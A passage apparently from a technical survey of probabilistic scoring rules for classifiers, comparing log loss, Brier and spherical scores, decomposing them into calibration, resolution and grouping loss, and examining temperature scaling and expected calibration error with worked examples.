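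On 23 data sets, with rules extracted from random forests, the mean log loss was 1.90 for the older method, RuleCOSI+, and 0.44 for RCProb. Obregon clipped predicted probabilities at a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If nearly all of RuleCOSI+'s loss came from assigning zero probability to the true class, a floor of 10⁻⁶ would have reduced it to about 0.76. RCProb would probably still have had the better log loss, but by a much smaller margin. The mean Brier scores were 0.228 for RuleCOSI+ and 0.210 for RCProb, and Obregon found no statistically significant difference between them. Obregon reports the Brier score alongside log loss because it needs no clipping.

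Clipping can also make log loss improper for very unlikely events. Obregon's formula clips only the probability of the true class. With a floor of 0.001 and an event whose true probability is 0.0005, forecasts of 0.0005 and 0 get the same penalty if the event occurs, because both are below the floor. If it does not occur, the forecast of 0 has no loss, while the forecast of 0.0005 has a small one. The expected loss is 0.00395 for the honest forecast and 0.00345 for the forecast of 0, so the forecaster does better by misreporting. The same holds for any event whose true probability is less than about 2.7 times the floor.

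Clipping at both ends avoids this incentive when there are two outcomes. For example, reports below 0.001 count as 0.001, and reports above 0.999 count as 0.999. The rule is still proper, because no report has a better expected score than the true probability. It is no longer strictly proper, because other reports can tie with the true probability. If an event has a true probability of 0.0005, reports of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 all have the same expected score. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, neither the incentive nor the ties matter in practice, but a floor of 0.01 would affect many forecasts of rare events.

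Another option is to limit the probabilities that forecasters can report. Greenberg's scoring system for a forecasting app reduces any answer above a set maximum to that maximum. If the maximum is 99%, the log loss on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 4.6. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of people's written forecasts, uses the Brier score instead. Its data contain many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which the researchers would have had to adjust before computing log loss.

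### The Brier score's limit and its conventions

The multi-class Brier score has an upper limit of 2, which a model reaches by giving a probability of 1 to a wrong class. Unlike log loss, it also depends on how the model divides probability among the classes that did not occur. If a model in a ten-class problem gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and a single wrong class 0.7, its Brier score is 0.98. If it instead divides the 0.7 equally among seven wrong classes, its Brier score is 0.56. The log loss is 1.204 in both cases.

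A model can therefore give the true class a lower probability and still get a better Brier score. If it gives the true class 0.25 and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes, its score is 0.625, which beats 0.98. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) calls this dependence on the probabilities given to events that did not happen a drawback of the Brier score. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) compares how the rules rank forecasts once the outcome is known, and concludes that log loss does better than the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version. But the dependence can also be useful, because a model that gives 0.7 to one wrong class is more likely to mislead someone than a model that spreads that probability over many classes.

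Researchers compute the Brier score in several ways. The table applies five of them to a forecast that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the class that occurred and 0.3 to one other class.

| Convention | Possible values | With two classes | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number, (q − y)² | 0 to 1 | 0.09 | – |
| Full vector, summed over all classes | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Full vector, divided by the number of classes m | 0 to 2/m | 0.09 | 0.018 |
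| Full vector with the sign reversed | −2 to 0 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Quadratic score, one minus the full vector | −1 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Obregon sums over all classes, while Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2012) divides by the number of classes. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) reverses the sign so that higher is better, as it is in the quadratic score Greenberg describes.

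These choices don't change which method does best on a single data set, as long as everyone uses the same one and readers know whether higher or lower scores are better. They can change the result when researchers average over data sets with different numbers of classes. Dividing by the number of classes gives a squared error on a two-class data set five times the weight of the same error on a ten-class data set.

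*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* further adjusts Brier scores because the forecasters chose their own questions and could improve their scores by choosing easy ones. For each question, the researchers subtract the mean Brier score of everyone who answered from each forecaster's score, then divide by the standard deviation. A forecaster who did better than average on a question gets a negative score, so the adjusted scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

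### A rare event

The Brier score compares probabilities by their absolute difference, while log loss is sensitive to their ratio. This matters most for rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001, and two models give it probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.002. The table shows each model's divergence, which is how much its expected loss exceeds that of forecasting the true probability.

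| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.00140 |
| 0.002 | 0.00000100 | 0.00031 |

If the true probability of an event is 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001 gets a slightly better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.002, because it is off by 0.0009 rather than 0.001. Log loss clearly favours the forecast of 0.002, because it is twice the true probability, while 0.0001 is a tenth of it. In 10,000 cases, the expected number of events is 10, but the forecast of 0.002 implies 20 and the forecast of 0.0001 implies one. Most people planning for such events would probably prefer the forecast of 0.002.

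The difference in expected Brier scores is also too small to detect in most test sets. In 10,000 cases, the forecast of 0.0001 gets the better average Brier score if at most ten events occur (a probability of about 58%), but the better average log loss only if at most six occur (about 13%). A benchmark would need about 30,000 cases with log loss, and about 1.6 million with the Brier score, for the difference in expected scores to reach twice its standard error.

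Serafini and colleagues studied this problem in earthquake forecasting, where a forecast typically divides a region into small squares and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each. These numbers can be converted into the probability of at least one earthquake. In one example, they set the true probability to 0.001 because this is comparable to the estimated probability of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. They point out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Under log loss, a forecast of zero for a possible event has an infinite expected loss.

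Serafini and colleagues also calculated how often each score would identify the better of two forecasts for 10,000 squares. The true probability of an earthquake was 0.001 in every square. One forecast gave this value and the other gave a third of it. They named a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. Log loss identified the correct forecast 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. This gap came from a difference of one earthquake, because log loss needed at least 12 squares with an earthquake to favour the correct forecast and the Brier score needed at least 13. Each score favoured the wrong forecast only 0.05% of the time, and the remaining comparisons were inconclusive. When the lower forecast was the correct one, both scores identified it about 15% of the time, and most comparisons were again inconclusive.

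In a more realistic case, they treated a published five-year forecast for 8,993 squares in Italy as the truth and multiplied all its probabilities by different constants. Probabilities a thousand times too low had a better expected Brier score than probabilities four times too high, but a worse expected log loss.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, uses a similar example to argue that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. An event has a probability of 1/10. One forecaster always reports 0 and another always reports 1/4. Their excess Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecast of 0 scores better. Jewson finds this unacceptable because that forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten. He acknowledges that his argument appeals to intuition and is not a mathematical proof.

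The forecast of 1/4 has the higher likelihood only if the event occurs at least once, although Jewson claims that it does in every sample. There is a 12% chance that the event never occurs in 20 cases, and then the forecast of 0 has the higher likelihood. Log loss severely penalises overconfidence about rare events only when the test set contains some of those events.

### The direction of error

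Machete asks which way each score leans when two forecasts are equally far from the truth. One is too confident and the other is too uncertain. He compares log loss and the Brier score with the spherical score, a third strictly proper rule. Written as a loss, the spherical score is

−q_y / √(Σ q_k²),

where q_y is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The denominator is the length of the forecast if one draws it as an arrow whose coordinates are the class probabilities. For a given true distribution, the expected score depends only on the angle between the forecast's arrow and the arrow for the truth. It is lowest when the arrows point in the same direction. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, this happens only when the forecast equals the truth, so the rule is strictly proper.

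The table gives the expected scores when the true probability is 0.7.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | −0.749 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | −0.762 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.22 | −0.752 |

All three scores are best at 0.7. Of the two wrong forecasts, 0.6 is too uncertain and 0.8 is too confident. Log loss is lower for 0.6, the spherical score is lower for 0.8, and the Brier score is the same for both. Log loss penalises 0.8 more because that forecast cuts the probability of the less likely outcome by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, while 0.6 cuts the probability of the more likely outcome by only a seventh.

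Machete proves that this holds for any event with two unequally likely outcomes. Let a be the probability of the likelier outcome, b = 1 − a the probability of the other, and e an error smaller than b. Take the expected log loss of reporting a + e and subtract the expected log loss of reporting a − e. The difference is zero when e = 0, and its slope in e is

2e²(a − b) / ((a² − e²)(b² − e²)).

This is positive whenever e is above zero, because a is greater than b and e is smaller than both. The overconfident forecast therefore always has the higher expected log loss, and the gap grows with the error.

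Log loss does not always favour the more uncertain forecast. If two forecasts are both too uncertain, the one nearer the true probability has the lower expected log loss. An overconfident forecast can beat an underconfident one if it is sufficiently closer to the true probability. When the true probability is 0.7, for example, a forecast of 0.78 has a lower expected log loss than one of 0.6, but a forecast of 0.795 has a higher one, even though it is also closer to 0.7.

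The result also does not extend to every case with three classes. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and two forecasts miss them by the same amounts in opposite directions: (0.46, 0.40, 0.14) and (0.54, 0.20, 0.26). The second forecast is slightly more uncertain, with an entropy of 1.005 against 0.999, but its expected log loss is also higher, at 1.060 against 1.056. Machete's result is therefore reliable for two-class problems but only a rough guide for benchmarks with many classes.

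Machete suggests choosing a score based on which errors do more harm. For seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain, he recommends log loss, because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short of water. For forecasts of extreme inflation, he recommends the spherical score, because exaggerating the risk could make people rush to buy things before prices rise.

### The case for each rule

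The main arguments for log loss are that it measures likelihood, depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, and distinguishes well between small probabilities. The heatwave study prefers it partly for the last reason, since extreme heatwaves are rare. The study also notes that neural networks already train on cross-entropy, which is log loss, so using it for evaluation keeps evaluation consistent with training.

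Bickel's further argument concerns human forecasters. Even under a proper score, someone who dislikes risk may distort their reports to avoid a very bad result. He finds that in many situations this distortion is smallest under log loss. Machete objects that people's preferences need not depend on the score in the way Bickel assumes. The argument has little bearing on benchmarks, since a trained classifier does not adjust its reports to avoid risk.

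For the quadratic rule, the best-known argument comes from Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. Selten, an economist, wanted a way to compare theories that predict the results of experiments with probabilities. He showed that the quadratic rule is the only one with four properties, apart from rescaled or shifted versions:

- The rule is strictly proper.
- Reordering the outcomes does not change the score.
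- Adding an outcome that has no chance of occurring does not change the score.
- The expected loss from using one theory when another is true stays the same if the two theories swap places.

Log loss has the first three properties but not the fourth, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric. For example, log loss penalises a forecast of 0.000001 for an event whose true probability is 0.001 about six times as heavily as the reverse mistake. Someone who does not yet know which of two theories is correct might reasonably want a score that treats them alike, but anyone who thinks that missing a real risk is worse than exaggerating a small one has reason to reject the fourth property.

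Selten also objected that log loss is far too sensitive to small differences between very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a billion and a theory gives it zero. Hardly any experiment could detect the error, yet the theory's expected log loss is infinite, while its excess Brier score is 10⁻¹⁸.

Greenberg raises a related problem from his work on the forecasting app. Under log loss, one very confident mistake can ruin a person's total, and he suspects this makes people afraid to give confident answers. His other concern applies to benchmarks of models as well as to people. If one or two terrible predictions determine the average, it takes many more cases to measure a forecaster's skill accurately.

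Defenders of log loss reply that giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens is a serious error and deserves a heavy penalty. Jewson argues that forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 should get the worst possible score when they are wrong, because nobody can be completely certain. Machete adds that Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating probabilities from counts, never gives zero to a possible event. After ten trials in which an event did not occur, the rule gives it a probability of 1/12. The reply is convincing for methods like RuleCOSI+, which assigned probabilities of 0 or 1 based on only a few examples, but weaker for Selten's example, where the error is too small to matter for most purposes.

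Log loss can heavily penalise a correct prediction if the test label is wrong. If a photograph of a cat is labelled as a dog, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999 can have a log loss of 13.8 on that image. Its multi-class Brier score would also be close to the maximum, but that maximum is only 2. Log loss is still proper for predicting the labels, and if 1% of them are wrong, a model should leave about 1% for that possibility. However, a benchmark meant to test how well models recognise what is in the photographs would then partly test how well they predict labelling mistakes.

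## How a score divides into calibration, resolution and noise

Two methods can have the same average log loss even though one is badly calibrated and the other gives easy and hard cases the same confidence. Any strictly proper score splits into three terms that separate these faults. The calibration term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The resolution term measures how much those frequencies differ between the method's confidence levels. The noise term measures how variable the outcomes are.

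### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the split to Murphy, who published it for the Brier score in 1973. For a binary event, all the cases with the same forecast form a group. Group g has the forecast q_g and contains a share w_g of the cases. The event occurs in a fraction o_g of the group's cases and a fraction o of all cases.

The mean Brier score within group g is

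o_g(1 − q_g)² + (1 − o_g)q_g² = (q_g − o_g)² + o_g(1 − o_g).

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency o_g in place of the true probability. Averaging the last term over the groups gives o − Σ w_g o_g². The mean of the squared frequencies equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so Σ w_g o_g² = o² + Σ w_g(o_g − o)². Substituting this gives

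Brier score = Σ w_g(q_g − o_g)² − Σ w_g(o_g − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability. The second sum is the resolution, which is subtracted, so more resolution means a better score. The final term, o(1 − o), is the outcome variance. It equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency.

The equation is exact only if every case in a group has the same forecast. Neural networks rarely give the same probability twice, so researchers usually put similar forecasts into bins, and the three parts then add up only approximately to the score.

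Suppose two methods each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Method A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Method B gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and all of them are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.7, and 30 of them are correct.

Method A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so its Brier score equals the outcome variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Method B's probabilities are 0.1 too low on half of its answers and 0.1 too high on the other half, so its calibration term is 0.01. The outcome frequencies in the two halves are 1.0 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from the overall 0.8, so its resolution is 0.04. Its Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.13, which is better than A's.

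### The same split for every proper score

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had already done so for binary events in 1982. In the general version, q_g, o_g and o are whole distributions over the outcomes, and d and H are the divergence and entropy of the chosen score:

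expected score = Σ w_g d(q_g, o_g) − Σ w_g d(o, o_g) + H(o).

The proof starts from the fact that expected loss equals entropy plus divergence, so the expected loss within group g is H(o_g) + d(q_g, o_g). A forecaster who always reports o has expected loss H(o_g) + d(o, o_g) in that group and H(o) overall. The average of H(o_g) is therefore H(o) minus the average of d(o, o_g). Substituting this into the average of the first expression gives the formula.

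For log loss, both divergences are Kullback-Leibler divergences and H is Shannon entropy. For a binary event, the calibration term is

Σ w_g [o_g log(o_g/q_g) + (1 − o_g) log((1 − o_g)/(1 − q_g))],

and replacing q_g with o gives the resolution. The table applies both versions to the two methods.

| Method and score | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Brier | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
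| B, Brier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| A, log loss | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B, log loss | 0.064 | 0.164 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

B also scores better under log loss, which penalizes its two errors unequally. Predicting 0.9 when the frequency is 1.0 adds 0.105 to the loss in that group, while predicting 0.7 when the frequency is 0.6 adds 0.023. Under the Brier score, each error adds 0.01.

### When the less calibrated method is better

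B is the better method for most purposes, as its scores indicate. Someone with time to check only half the answers could check those to which B gave a confidence of 0.7 and find all 20 errors. With A, they would have to choose answers at random and would find about 10. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct. Relabelling 0.9 as 1.0 and 0.7 as 0.6 lowers its Brier score to 0.12 and its log loss to 0.337, though 50 correct answers don't justify a confidence of exactly 1.0. Relabelling can't give A any resolution, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

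Bröcker describes this advantage in terms of sufficiency. One method is sufficient for another if its forecasts alone, with random draws if necessary, are enough to produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the other's. B is sufficient for A because anyone can report 0.8 every time. If both methods are calibrated, the sufficient one's expected score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. If they are not, the sufficient method may score worse because its miscalibration can outweigh its extra resolution.

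Suppose a user takes confidence values at face value and accepts an answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold, which depends on how serious errors are. At every threshold, B's values lead to decisions at least as good as A's. Not every method with a better score has this property.

Method C, for example, gives confidences of 0.99 and 0.85 to the same two halves. Its Brier score is 0.151 and its log loss is 0.433, so it also beats A on both. If using a correct answer gains one point and using a wrong one loses five, an answer is worth using only if its chance of being correct is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who trusts C uses all 100 answers and loses 20 points, while someone who trusts A uses none and loses nothing. A user who must act on a method's stated probabilities and cannot recalibrate them may therefore be better off with the method with the worse score.

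### More accurate classifiers

The same trade-off lets an accurate but badly calibrated classifier win a benchmark. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet 110, a 110-layer network, misclassified 27.8% of the test images, and LeNet 5, a much older five-layer design, misclassified 44.9%. ResNet 110 had the better log loss, 1.498 against 1.664, but its expected calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet 5. A benchmark that reported only log loss would rank ResNet 110 above LeNet 5 for uncertainty estimation, although ResNet 110's confidence was much further from its accuracy.

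In label scoring, the outcome term depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for every method on the same test set. A more accurate classifier scores better through higher resolution, because its predictive distributions separate the classes better. In correctness scoring, the outcome term itself depends on accuracy. If a method gives every answer a confidence equal to the method's overall accuracy, raising that accuracy from 80% to 95% lowers its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.0475, even though the method is no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

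A better log loss or Brier score is therefore not enough to show that a method estimates uncertainty better.

### Grouping loss

Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated classifier can still give wrong probabilities for individual cases. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to two subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

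Grouping loss is the part of the score that comes from such differences among cases with the same forecast. Write a for the true distribution for a given input. The expected score is then

average d(q_g, o_g) + average d(o_g, a) + average H(a).

The three terms are the calibration term, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. In the cancer example, the two subgroups must be equally large to average 60%, so the grouping loss is 0.16.

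Suppose that method B's two groups of answers have true chances of 1.0 and 0.6 of being correct, and that A's answers divide into the same two groups. A's Brier score of 0.16 then consists of 0.04 of grouping loss and 0.12 of irreducible loss. B's score of 0.13 consists of 0.01 of miscalibration and the same 0.12 of irreducible loss. A's grouping loss equals the resolution that B has and A lacks. Recalibration cannot remove it, because changing the confidence assigned to a group leaves the same cases grouped together.

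The true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar confidence and use a decision tree to divide them into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each input. They use half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure how often the network is right in each. If a network is right 70% of the time at confidence 0.7, but 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that confidence level is at least 0.01. This estimate omits variation within the regions, so the true value may be higher. They also correct for the upward bias caused by using bins and by having few cases in each region.

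"Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks" reports tests of 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny appeared calibrated but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The tests found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but none was detected on familiar ones. Because the estimates are lower bounds, they can reveal grouping loss more reliably than they can rule it out.

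### Temperature scaling

If a classifier's raw output, or logit, for class k is z_k, scaling with temperature T gives that class the probability

q_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when the temperature T is 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 when T is 2. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data.

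With T fixed, temperature scaling maps different predictive distributions to different scaled distributions. The groups in the decomposition therefore stay the same, and so does the resolution of the full distributions. Any improvement in expected log loss must come from the calibration term. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered ResNet 110's log loss by 0.454 and LeNet 5's by only 0.008. Sampling error aside, ResNet 110's calibration term was therefore at least 0.454 before scaling.

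Guo and colleagues report the following results for CIFAR-100. They fitted the temperatures on 5,000 held-out images and tested on 10,000 others.

| Network | Error rate | ECE before scaling | Log loss before scaling | Log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.013 | 0.903 |
| ResNet 110 with stochastic depth | 24.9% | 12.7% | 1.116 | 0.861 |
| Wide ResNet 32 | 28.0% | 15.0% | 1.343 | 1.057 |
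| ResNet 110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| LeNet 5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

Before scaling, log loss ranks the four newer networks in the same order as ECE. After scaling, two pairs swap places, and log loss ranks all five networks in the same order as their error rates. The order after scaling also matches the error rates for the same five designs on CIFAR-10. Scaling reduced ResNet 110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

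Guo and colleagues traced this miscalibration to the way the networks learn. They tracked a ResNet with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, as it trained on CIFAR-100. When they reduced the learning rate after 250 passes through the training data, the test error and test log loss both fell sharply. As training continued, the network overfit in its probabilities but not in its choice of class, so the log loss rose again while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

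Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, and the added confidence increases the loss from those mistakes. For example, a model that is right 71% of the time with a confidence of 0.71 has a correctness log loss of 0.602. If its accuracy rises to 73% but its confidence rises to 0.95, the loss increases to 0.846. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to have higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They do not claim to have shown that these choices cause miscalibration.

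### Comparing methods at their best temperatures

A ranking by raw log loss therefore depends partly on miscalibration that adjusting a single number, the temperature, can mostly correct. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that such rankings can be arbitrary and that benchmarks should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. They call this measure the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the negative of the log loss after temperature scaling.

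CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no separate validation set, and holding back training images would make the results hard to compare with those of models trained on the full set. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half and compute the score on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times and average the results. They use this procedure to compare nine ensembling techniques, with four network architectures on the two CIFAR sets and one on ImageNet.

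Fitting the temperature changed several rankings. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two of the four architectures. On CIFAR-10, a single network came close to dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation on every architecture except VGG16. (The Laplace approximation draws parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values.) The table shows the log loss on CIFAR-10 after scaling. Every method except the single network averages ten predictions.

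| Method | WideResNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.125 | 0.223 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.224 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.095 | 0.148 |

On WideResNet, much of the apparent advantage of the three Bayesian-style methods came from a better default temperature. The deep ensemble's advantage remained.

A third change was test-time augmentation, which gives each member of an ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. On ImageNet, this made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their raw log loss. With scaling, augmentation improved the log loss of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739 and reduced its error rate from 20.6% to 19.4%. With only five networks, augmentation worsened even the scaled log loss, from 0.823 to 0.855. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to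 the extreme random crops usually used for ImageNet, and report that milder crops avoid it.

They also used the scaled log loss to express each technique as the number of independently trained networks that would achieve the same score. On ImageNet, averaging 50 predictions from variational inference was equivalent to only 1.2 networks. Fifty snapshots saved at intervals while training one network were equivalent to 4.2.

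The scaled score is fairer, but it adds less to what accuracy already shows. Across the methods that Ashukha and colleagues tested, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling and above 0.95 after it. A benchmark that reports accuracy and scaled log loss may therefore rank methods in nearly the same order on both.

### What users will meet

The main objection to this proposal is that it hides a defect that users will experience. Someone who downloads a classifier and uses its probabilities directly gets the unscaled values. If ResNet 110 is overconfident by 16 percentage points, users won't learn this from a benchmark score computed after correction. The reply is that a developer with a few thousand labelled examples has little excuse for skipping the correction, because Guo and colleagues found that fitting a temperature takes a fraction of a second.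 This is a good reply only for teams that have such examples.

Distribution shift makes the objection stronger. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, and Ashukha and colleagues limit their proposal to that setting. Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperatures on unshifted data and tested on shifted data, as a real user would have to. Temperature scaling helped the single network less than ensembling did on altered CIFAR-10 images, and made it worse on the advertising data. Fitting the temperature on half of the shifted test set would have measured how well each method does when labelled data from the new conditions is already available. For tests under shift, the temperature should therefore be fitted on unshifted data and kept fixed.

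*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies both unscaled and scaled predictions, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, because the unscaled score describes the model as released and the gap between the two scores shows how much of its loss one parameter can remove.

With an ensemble, researchers must also decide whether to scale each member's prediction or the average. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites a finding by Wu and Gales that averaging individually calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose an event occurs half the time, and two calibrated networks each predict its probability as either 0.9 or 0.1, with independent mistakes. When both predict 0.9, the event occurs 98.8% of the time, but their average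 is still 0.9. Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.061 but raises the calibration term from 0 to 0.006. Fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction can correct the underconfidence.

### Reporting the parts separately

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits a proper score into miscalibration, grouping loss and residual uncertainty to explain why an ensemble can have a better score but worse calibration. The split also shows how much recalibration could improve the score, since recalibration can remove only the miscalibration. Boosting, which builds a model in stages, may similarly gain resolution at each stage while its calibration drifts, so the paper recommends a final recalibration.

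The calibration and resolution terms are harder to estimate than the total score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated method has ten confidence levels close to 0.8, with ten answers at each. Chance differences between stated confidence and observed frequency give it an average calibration term of about 0.016, which is larger than method B's. The same differences inflate the resolution term by nearly as much, so the two errors almost cancel in the total score.

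The choice of bins is also arbitrary. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* describes a method by Dimitriadis and colleagues (2021) that doesn't need bins. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting recalibration that never reverses the order of two forecasts. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination, their name for resolution, is the score of a constant forecast minus the recalibrated score. For method B, the constant forecast scores 0.16, the original forecasts 0.13 and the recalibrated forecasts 0.12, so miscalibration is 0.01 and discrimination is 0.04, the same as before. Isotonic regression can still fit noise in a small test set.

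*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) extends the decomposition beyond classification and uses the calibration term on its own as a measure. With a strictly proper score, this term is zero only if the model is calibrated. The paper also derives upper bounds on the term. For the Brier score, the score itself is a simple upper bound, because the outcome variance is never smaller than the resolution. This bound is tight for very accurate models but loose for others. For method B, the bound is 0.13, while the calibration term is 0.01.

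## Calibration error and ranking measures as alternatives

Many benchmarks measure calibration directly instead of extracting it from a proper score. The expected calibration error (ECE) remains the most common measure even though its estimates are known to be biased, according to *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022). Other benchmarks check only whether wrong answers have lower confidence than correct ones, regardless of the size of the confidence values.

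### Computing the expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a benchmark sorts the test answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. Write n for the number of answers, n_m for the number in bin m, acc_m for the fraction of those that are correct and conf_m for their mean confidence. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) |acc_m − conf_m|.

The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues gives ten bins of equal width as the typical choice. The table uses these bins for methods A and B from the earlier example, which each get 80 of 100 questions right. A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, while B gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.7 to the rest.

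| Method and bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B, 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Method A has an ECE of 0 and method B has an ECE of 0.1, so ECE ranks A first, although B has the better Brier score and log loss. Any method can get an ECE close to zero the way A does if its developer measures its accuracy on held-out data and reports that number as the confidence of every answer.

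Gruber and Buettner point out a subtler version of this trick for two-class problems. A developer can replace all the model's probabilities with two values, one for each predicted class, set to the observed frequencies. The model then makes the same predictions and is calibrated, but no longer distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 for method B. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It can overstate miscalibration, because the largest gap may come from a bin with only a few answers.

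### How the bins change the result

Method B's ECE falls from 0.1 to 0 if the benchmark uses two bins instead of ten, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for those above. All 100 answers then fall into the upper bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8. B is underconfident in half its answers and overconfident in the other half, and the two errors cancel. With unlimited data, merging bins cannot raise the ECE, so the value for any fixed set of bins is a lower bound on the true average gap.

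Narrower bins can make a calibrated method look miscalibrated when data are limited. The perfectly calibrated method above has ten answers at each of ten confidence levels close to 0.8. If each level has its own bin, chance alone gives the method an expected ECE of about 0.097, almost as high as B's. The expected ECE falls to about 0.032 with 1,000 answers in the same ten bins, and to about 0.010 with 10,000.

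This bias also distorts comparisons. Suppose another method gives the same answers but assigns 100% confidence to all of them. Its expected ECE is 0.2 at every sample size, because the accuracy in a bin can't exceed 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy never changes sign. The expected difference between the two methods is only 0.10 with 100 answers, but 0.19 with 10,000. Gruber and Buettner derive a general approximation in which the estimated ECE falls as the test set grows, and falls fastest for well-calibrated models. Their simulations with models of known calibration agree with it.

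Some researchers put the same number of answers in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins. But they still have to choose how many bins to use, and no number works best for every model and test set.

### Errors outside the top answer

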